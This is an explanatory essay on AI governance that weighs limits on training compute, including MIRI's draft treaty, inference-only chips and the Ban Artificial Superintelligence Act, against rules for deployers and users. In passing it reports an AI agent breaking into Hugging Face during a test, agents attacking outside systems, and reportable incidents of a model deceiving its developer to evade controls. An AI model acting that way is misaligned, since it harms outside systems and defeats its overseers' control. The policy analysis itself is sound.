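# Enforcing limits on AI training, compared with regulating those who deploy and use AI

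## What can be regulated, and what makes a rule enforceable

One dispute in AI regulation is about when governments should step in to limit harm. A government can restrict or forbid the computation that produces a model while a company is still building it, or it can wait until someone puts the finished model to work and hold that person or organisation responsible for what happens. Restrictions on training could stop a dangerous model before it exists, provided that someone can find the training and halt it. Rules for deployment and use deal with conduct that courts already know how to judge, but the damage may come first. Since a rule can be desirable and still be unenforceable, it helps to look at each stage of a model's life and see whom a state could order to do what.

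### From chips to harm

A company that wants to build a large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, needs thousands of specialised chips, which it buys, or rents from a cloud provider. The computing power of these chips is called compute, and it is often measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The supply of chips depends on very few firms. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that a single Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print such chips, and a single German company makes the precision mirrors inside those machines. A state could ban chip exports, require owners to register their chips, or permit only certain designs. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday are among more than two dozen researchers who proposed a version of the last option in October 2026.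 Under their proposal, factories would for perhaps ten years make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models well but are of no practical use for training new ones.

Once the chips are in place, the company becomes a developer, an organisation that trains a model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most of the work has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the developer exposes the model to enormous amounts of data and the computer adjusts the weights until a general-purpose base model results. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has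 travelled, as opposed to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, running at full speed.

A state could ban training runs above a certain size, require permission for them, or require developers to report them. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Heim and Koessler favor training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider, such as the cloud provider, can check it without learning trade secrets.

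In post-training, the developer then refines the base model by fine-tuning it on narrower data, rewarding good answers and teaching it to use tools. This makes compute thresholds harder to draft. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pretraining compute, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, yet they report that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Those figures are from 2024 and may be out of date. They would still count only pretraining compute, because many firms fine-tune the same model many times and re-measuring it each time would be impractical. The EU's AI Act counts all training compute up to deployment. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, would have treated a covered model as a new one once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

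Once a model is trained, its developer can use it before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model it has not released, for instance to write code or to test what the model can do. A state could station inspectors in the company or forbid internal use until the model has passed certain tests. Drafters easily overlook this stage. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the platform Hugging Face. That breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch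 Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill as worded would probably not have covered it.

Limits on a released model are much easier to enforce if the company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. The company can then watch for abuse and cut people off, and a state can order it to switch the model off. The US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the company instead releases an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, no single recipient of an order can recall it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to turn models off, but only those they "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by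 Silicon Valley* (2024).

Finally, a deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the model in a product, service or decision, and a user gives the system its tasks. Most harm so far associated with AI, such as fraud or unfair loan decisions, occurs at this stage. A state can forbid particular uses, set standards for them, or apply existing law. For example, an executive order of June 2026 directs the US Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime under existing statutes. One organisation may hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops models, deploys them in ChatGPT and uses them itself, so a rule for deployers may apply to the same company as a rule for developers, but at a later stage.

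### Ban, licence, report, liability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Anyone who recklessly breached certain provisions could face 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

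A licensing rule allows an act only after an authority has approved it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Approval can also attach to the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, with reapproval every ten years. The strength of a licensing rule depends heavily on what happens when the authority is slow. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. If the agency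 is too understaffed to finish its reviews in time, the rule does little more than delay releases.

A duty to report leaves the developer free to proceed as long as it informs the authority. Registration is a standing duty that requires anyone who holds certain chips, runs a certain cluster (a large group of linked chips) or trains a certain model to tell an authority. Other reports are required when particular events occur. The *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists reportable incidents under the FRONTIER Act, including theft of weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

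Under liability rules, nobody needs permission in advance, but a court can make whoever causes damage pay for it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and make both developers and deployers liable, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

Rules such as bans, testing requirements and liability can apply at almost any stage, from training to use. A legislature could ban a use, or make a developer liable for an accident during training. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of December 2026, would place government evaluators inside the companies, require tests before internal as well as external deployment, make developers liable, and create powers to block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow. So the choice between regulating training and regulating use is separate from the choice between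 strict and lenient rules.

### Can anyone enforce it?

A rule is enforceable if an authority can detect a breach, trace it to the party responsible, and stop or punish that party in time, all at an acceptable cost.

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Detecting the very largest runs looks feasible. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, took more than 100,000 chips in one Texas data centre for four to six months, which is hard to disguise. But the cluster rule counted only machines in a single data centre, so a developer that spread one run over several smaller sites (distributed training) might have had no cluster to report, though it would still have had to report the model.

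Fithian notes that chips can be traced through the records created when firms make, sell and depreciate them, and that a business that hides its chips from the tax authorities forfeits a large deduction. Rented chips are harder to trace because the customer may be a front for someone else. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' names, means of payment and internet addresses.

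Time is the awkward part. A cluster at the order's limit could in theory finish 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days; at a third of that speed it would need about five weeks. A quarterly report could easily arrive after the run had ended. Punishment has its own arithmetic: a fine deters only if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the offender gains. The AI Kill Switch Act would set fines of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. That is more than the $500 million in annual revenue at which a system comes under the bill, but for a system that earned ten times as much it might be a price worth paying. (Defying an emergency order would cost up to ten times more.)

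Enforcing a rule means paying inspectors and exposing trade secrets to them, and a rule that is too broad also stops useful work. A compute threshold limits these burdens to some extent, because only rich organisations can afford training runs above it.

No law achieves full compliance, and most laws do not need it. If people evade a tenth of all tax, the treasury loses a tenth of its revenue, but the rest still pays for schools, and the tax office can collect the unpaid tax years later with interest. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would be different, because one breach of the rules could do more damage than all the compliance had prevented, and nobody could undo that damage.

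If N organisations are able and willing to break a limit on training, and each has an independent chance p of getting away with it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With invented figures of 20 organisations and a 5% chance each, that is 64%. Catching 95% of evaders would be an excellent result for a tax office, but a regulator who must prevent every breach would more likely than not fail at that rate.

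The rule may still be worth having even if some organisations break it. Suppose each forbidden model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the rule, all 20 organisations train one and the overall risk is about 18%; with it, the risk is about 1%. If instead every such model were certain to cause a catastrophe, the rule would only reduce the risk from 100% to 64%, which is poor protection unless the delay itself is valuable. How many breaches are tolerable depends on how bad a single one is likely to be, so people who disagree about that will disagree about enforcement even if they agree on the facts about chips.

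How easily a rule can be enforced also depends on how many actors could break it. Fithian says that any discussion of verification, or checking that another party keeps to a rule, has to begin with the scale of violation one worries about. He thinks the prospects are good for frontier training because hardly anyone can do it; he says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Verification would be harder for a smaller model that was still dangerous, or after further algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

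### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) brought the idea of halting AI training to a wide public. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not act, and they also asked for liability rules and tracking of large pools of compute. No pause followed. President Biden's executive order only required developers to report their large training runs, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have gone further. It required developers to be capable of a full shutdown before they began to train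 a covered model (bill text in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*), and to give the state attorney general their safety plans. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He agreed with the bill's author, however, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

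The EU kept its threshold, but the US government did not return to the matter until 2026. The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out licensing. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems made the question urgent, and that the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres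 had weighed heavily on their choice. By early December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress, none of which had passed.

Advocates of restricting or halting training argue that a state must act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards its weights may spread beyond anyone's control. Advocates of regulating deployers and users argue that the danger lies in what people do with a model, and that the law should bind those people. Advocates of compute thresholds and registration would use the size of a training run to decide which developers a government should watch, and tests of the model to decide what those developers must do.

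## The case for restricting or halting training

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more chips than running it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a model, while a few are enough to run it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose researchers want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. His argument for acting at the training stage starts from this difference in chips. To prevent training, a government has to watch a fairly small number of enormous data centres, but to prevent people from running a finished model, it has to watch every room that could hold a rack or two of servers.

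Weights are also easy to carry off. According to Barnett, the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold such a model.

A government could instead let the training go ahead, test the model, and order the developer to delete it if the tests went badly. Barnett's objection is that nobody knows how to verify a deletion. Developers spread many copies of the weights across different chips during training and save intermediate versions as they go, so an ordinary run leaves copies in many places. Tamper-proof logs of the whole run might not settle the matter either. Attackers can sometimes recover data from a chip by measuring physical traces such as its power use, and a developer who wanted to keep a secret copy would find this much easier than an outsider would. So a state that had honestly destroyed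 every copy still could not prove it to a rival. (Within one country the problem is probably milder, since the threat of prison may persuade most engineers to hand over the backups.)

Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, to include those that could cause a catastrophe themselves, those that could substantially help to build one that would, and those that somebody could modify into either kind. He includes the second kind because a model that can do AI research may discover better training methods just by being run. Each discovery lowers the compute needed to train the next dangerous model, until a limit on training compute no longer prevents anything. A state that follows this reasoning has to halt training well before it produces a model that could cause a catastrophe itself.

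Barnett also lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could recover from each. He thinks they could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, but could reverse the spread of chips only with difficulty. Once someone has developed or released a dangerous model, he considers recovery almost impossible. A government that halts training too early can lift the halt a year later, but one that halts too late may be unable to regain control. Since nobody can say in advance when a halt would be too late, he recommends erring on the early side.

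This argument assumes that the models already in use are not dangerous in Barnett's wide sense, which is why his plan lets people keep running them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, had acknowledged that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to concentrate on inference, and rules for training would matter less. By the autumn of 2026 the assumption looked more doubtful. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar claimed that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI, in a press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If that is right and the help is substantial, some existing models are already dangerous in Barnett's sense. A halt to training would still prevent worse ones, but it would have to come with controls on running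 the models that exist.

### A treaty with a ceiling on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns MIRI's position into a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would remain unrestricted. The A100, the older chip in Heim and Koessler's example, performs about 10²² operations in a year at full speed, so monitoring would begin at what one such chip can do in a year, and the ban at what a hundred can do. President Biden's executive order had only required runs to be reported, and its threshold was a hundred times higher than the one for the treaty's ban.

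The ceiling is so low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and Scher and his co-authors consider a limit that is too high a much worse mistake than one that is too low. They also expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a more capable model than it does now. Their limit would have ruled out some models that were on the market when they wrote. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the treaty, people could keep using both models, but nobody could train a successor with as much compute.

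The draft articles reportedly also forbid post-training above 10²³ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at best, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster just under the limit is therefore too slow to be much use for forbidden training, but it could still run forbidden inference, because fifteen H100s have 1,200 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for a stolen model of one terabyte. The coalition would have to register much smaller clusters to catch that, which illustrates Barnett's asymmetry.

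Limits on compute work only as long as dangerous models need a lot of it. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on distributed training. The coalition would check on researchers partly through interviews and whistle-blowers. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft for a liberal democracy to accept, since they limit what people may investigate. Barnett does not think governments could restrain AI for more than a few months without them.

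Scher and colleagues think a partial halt would not last, so the draft gives considerable attention to states outside the coalition. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the US and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The coalition would first offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, it would turn to export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt a superintelligence project directly. Barnett explicitly mentions military force as a last resort, as in the most extreme efforts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

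Scher and his co-authors expect nearly all states to join a coalition of the two superpowers, which may well be right if both are frightened enough to threaten force over a data centre. But they admit that the political will for any such agreement does not yet exist, and they offer their text for governments to have ready if that changes.

### Chips that cannot train

Under MIRI's treaty, most chips could still train a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them to do so. Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues propose a "hardwired pause", which would gradually replace those chips with inference-only chips that cannot train such a model.

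Training repeats a cycle in which the model produces an output, the computer works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and it adjusts the weights slightly. Inference needs only the first of these steps, so engineers can build a chip that performs that step quickly and the others poorly. Holliday says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that inference-only chips would restrict the operations that training requires, and that manufacturers could also make them run only models that had passed safety standards. Such chips would hinder an AI system trying to train its successor just as they would hinder a human.

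The strictest version builds the weights of one approved model into the chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a design that encodes weights in the routing of the chip's metal wires, an approach engineers have explored since the 1980s. Because the wiring is fixed, nobody can retrain the chip's weights. The chip also saves a lot of work by not fetching weights from memory, although a language model still has to move intermediate results around while it answers.

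Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want hardware for a model that its developer will replace within months. Fithian and Holliday, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, point out in an op-ed in Mint that a pause would remove this drawback, because the approved models would stay current for years. The pause would thus help create a market for the hardware that enforces it. They do not discuss what would happen if someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a hardwired model. Its developer could not correct the weights, so operators would have to filter the model's inputs and outputs or buy new chips.

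Under the plan, factories first stop making chips that can train AI models. Governments register and monitor the existing training chips while production of inference-only chips grows, and owners then retire the old ones. After that, a government that wanted to break the agreement would first have to obtain new training chips, which takes much longer than starting a training run on chips it already has.

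Stopping chip production looks like the easy part of enforcement. Besides the Dutch and German monopolies in lithography, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three companies that make all the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and one, TSMC of Taiwan, that makes almost all the advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins the parts. According to the paper, nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such a factory is too large and complex. China has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own. According to Fithian, it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

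The existing chips are a bigger worry. The authors concede in Mint that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of them, and Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for checking what chips are doing will take some time to become reliable. If states do not trust those tools, Barnett's fallback is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power. This would be easy to verify, but it would end the useful inference that makes a pause bearable. Once inference-only chips are plentiful, they could supply that inference instead. Until then, the hardwired pause depends on the same kind of inspection as MIRI's treaty.

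According to the paper, a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The paper covers only the case in which the US and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. Fithian thinks export controls could considerably slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one.

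### A national ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. It relies on ordinary domestic law, with a regulator, permits and prison sentences. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. Both versions went to committee.

The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a limit that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. This limit is ten times MIRI's ceiling, so a company could still train a model like DeepSeek-R1. The pause would stop developers from training or fine-tuning covered systems and from deploying any they had not yet released, according to The Standard. Models already on the market could stay there. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*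 explains that when the pause ended, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying one. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

Companies that broke the rules could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets involved. Individuals could face a ten-year ban from the industry and up to 20 years in prison, a maximum the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

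Sanders and Casar argue that compulsion is needed because voluntary promises have failed. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and they accuse all three of taking no meaningful steps to honour this. The charge is a little too strong. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after discovering how good its model Astra was at hacking. But she adds that outside testers then told the company they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Each company fears that its rivals will take its customers and researchers if it waits, so competition may lead it to break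 even a sincere promise.

The weakest part of the bill is its definition of superintelligence, which it bans permanently and which people could face 20 years in prison for developing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that chatbots already on sale met this description. The bill as introduced instead covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This wording is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans provide the standard, how to count domains, or what test could safely show that a system could disempower humanity.

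It is also unclear when the pause would end. Because that depends on the new department's staff and rules, a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who disliked the pause could shorten it by rushing out lenient rules. Someone else would presumably have to do much of the enforcing while the department was being set up.

The bill would have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence a company built. If Barnett is right about deletion, officials could watch technicians wipe the machines and still not know whether a copy survived elsewhere. Protection would therefore depend mostly on the pause on training, and the ban on superintelligence would mainly discourage companies from trying to build it.

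A US law also cannot stop a developer in another country. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but until other countries agreed, the halt would be unilateral, and Scher and colleagues expect a unilateral halt to gain about six months. The bill's chances in Congress were poor when Sanders introduced it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, another original sponsor, wants the party to take up the bill on the first day of the new Congress.

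### What inspectors would have to find

The three proposals differ greatly in how small a breach they aim to catch. The hardwired pause covers only training well beyond the present frontier. Mint states that such training would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were being used for something else. It acknowledges that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and does not try to prevent it. Inspectors would look for factories, shipments of equipment, and very large stocks of old chips.

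MIRI's treaty would be much harder to enforce. The smallest training run it forbids uses 10²⁴ operations, which about 200 H100s could perform in five months at 40% of full speed. That many chips could fit in an office building. Astra used more than 100,000 chips for a similar time, roughly 500 times as many. The coalition would also have to detect secret research, which may leave no physical trace.

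Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the smallest forbidden training run from scratch would take about 2,000 H100s for those five months. A run that size is easier to find, especially in one country whose police can search a data centre. But the bill also forbids fine-tuning any covered system during the pause. Fine-tuning needs so little compute that, if a covered system's weights are public, anyone with a few rented chips could break the law at home. To enforce the permanent ban, officials would have to detect a capability, which they can measure properly only by testing a finished model, after the moment that matters most to Barnett has passed.

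A higher limit is easier to enforce, but it lets developers train more capable models beneath it. The best limit therefore depends on how large a training run must be to be dangerous. Someone who thinks that only models far beyond Astra are a threat can accept the hardwired pause. Scher and his co-authors consider it insufficient because they fear that better methods will make much smaller runs dangerous too.

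### What a halt would cost

The MIRI researchers concede that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that it opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does. They say a ban is usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence. The proposal for a hardwired pause adds that the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists, since no newcomer could train a better model, and that governments would have to regulate them accordingly.

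The most serious objection is that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI. If it would speed up the search for treatments, some patients whom it could have saved will die during a ten-year halt, and that loss is also irreversible. Rodriguez replies that a halt would leave today's models in use, and that these alone could transform science, medicine and the economy because people have barely begun to exploit them. This is a good answer to people who think a halt would mean switching off ChatGPT, but it is less convincing about discoveries that today's models cannot make. For those, the hardwired pause proposal includes "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent projects.

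MIRI's main reply is that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that societies impose strict safety rules on risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry. Expert opinion is more divided than this suggests. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

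Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the number. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Around 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade. If a ten-year halt removed the entire risk, it would be worth its cost in lives even if AI could otherwise have prevented every death in the world during that time. But suppose that the halt only lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, because some country cheated or because the decade went by without much progress on safety. It would then save 80 million expected lives, and AI would have to prevent only about 13% of deaths over the decade for the halt to be a mistake. The same is true for someone who thinks that the risk was 1% to begin with and that a halt would remove all of it. (This counts only people now alive. Including future generations would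 strengthen the case for a halt considerably.)

A government can accept everything Barnett says about training and inference and still oppose a halt, because it thinks the risk is small or doubts that a halt would reduce it by much. He asks such governments only to find out where the chips are, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, fund research on monitoring, and require developers to report what their models can do. None of these measures stops anyone from training a model, and he expects them to cost relatively little, but without them a government that later changed its mind might no longer be able to impose a halt.

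## The case for regulating deployers and users

Most people who oppose a halt to training still want the law to bind whoever puts a model to work. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. He wrote the essay for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit if governments left developers alone. But the argument doesn't depend on that interest, and several academics make a version of it.

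### Harm depends on use

A government that wants less fraud can prosecute fraudsters, or it can require everyone who builds a tool that fraudsters might use to assess the danger in advance. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* calls the second approach "a bank shot", an indirect way to reduce a harm that prosecution targets directly. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, made a similar point in 2024 about electric motors. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if manufacturers were held responsible for every harmful use, they would either close or make motors too weak to be much use.

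Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) why a developer is often badly placed to prevent misuse. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or phishing depends on who will receive it and where its links lead. A model asked to write the email lacks this information, but an email provider can check both. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the best defences against this kind of misuse lie downstream of the model.

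This reasoning works well for outputs that are harmless in one setting and criminal in another, which probably account for most of what people do with AI. It works badly for the few outputs that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as reliable instructions for making a pandemic virus. It also doesn't cover harm that occurs before a model has any customers, as in the Hugging Face breach.

### A defendant with an address

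A training run injures nobody directly, so nobody complains about it, and a state that wants to find an illegal one has to search. When a deployer's system causes harm, there is usually a victim with a reason to report it and, if the sum is large enough, a lawyer willing to prove it. Victims thus do much of the detecting at their own expense. (This fails when they don't know that they are victims. Someone whom a model wrongly refuses a loan may never learn why.)

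Most states have no company near the frontier of AI, but they can still regulate the deployers within their borders. Portugal, for example, cannot stop a training run in Texas or Hangzhou, but it can inspect a hospital in Lisbon, fine it, or forbid it to use a particular system, and the hospital cannot move abroad. Most states also have medicines agencies and bank supervisors that already know what safe conduct looks like in their field, whereas a new AI department would have to learn this for every field at once.

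In the same guide, a16z also objects that audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures take time and money that large companies have and start-ups lack. This is a strong objection to duties that fall on every developer, but a much weaker one to rules that apply only once a training run reaches 10²⁶ operations, a scale few start-ups could afford.

### "Just distributed computing"

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks AI is the wrong thing to regulate. In *It's just distributed computing*, he argues that what people call AI is a varied set of machine-learning applications, all of which run on a worldwide system of linked devices, networks, data and software. Primitive forms of AI have existed since the 1950s, and he uses three case studies to show that large-scale machine learning has been part of the internet since the internet's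 rise and raised the same worries then as now.

If that is right, a government cannot control AI without controlling nearly everything else. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, says it would need comprehensive rules for data, controls on making and distributing chips, effective governance of the internet, and regulation of cloud providers and software. No state has authority over all of these. He expects such proposals either to fail or to concentrate power so much that their supporters may regret it, and he says the harms would include restrictions on free expression and competition.

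Mueller's objection applies only partly to a compute threshold. A law covering training runs above the threshold would have to count operations but not define intelligence, and for now it would bind few organisations. Even so, a state may struggle to tell from outside what the machines are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Mueller's objection is stronger when the limit is low. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of clusters of little more than 16 chips and restrict research into better methods, which begins to look like control of computing in general.

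Mueller's objection also counts against some of his allies, because if nobody can separate AI from the rest of computing, a law for "deployers of AI" is about as hard to draft as a law for developers. His position seems to favour laws that do not mention AI and forbid fraud, discrimination or trespass by any means. It also relies on a low estimate of the danger. In *The Myth of AGI*, he attributes fears of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most things people can, to three related fallacies. Someone who doesn't share that diagnosis could accept everything he writes about computing and still think the controls are justified.

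### Who should be liable

People who want to regulate use disagree about how liable a developer should be for what others do with its model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would regulate only applications. During the dispute over SB 1047, he warned that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would stop them from developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about resilience, society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them, than about assigning blame.

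The position of a16z is more qualified than its slogan. Speakers on the firm's January 2026 podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argue that rules for development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon obsolete. They recommend focusing on use, but only until people better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing tools. The first of nine pillars in a16z's *A roadmap for federal AI legislation* is to punish harmful uses. Others would protect against catastrophic cyber risks and set a national standard for model transparency, which would presumably bind developers.

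In March 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress. The framework cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino's *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the framework also seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of differing state laws. The Great American AI Act, a separate draft bill in Congress, distinguishes development from use more exactly. It would override state laws on developing models but not those on using or deploying them, according to Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI.

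By the autumn the administration was relying on the liability it had been wary of in March. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products and argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But she also quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for preventing harm from their models or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. The administration's approach therefore depends on questions that courts have yet to answer.

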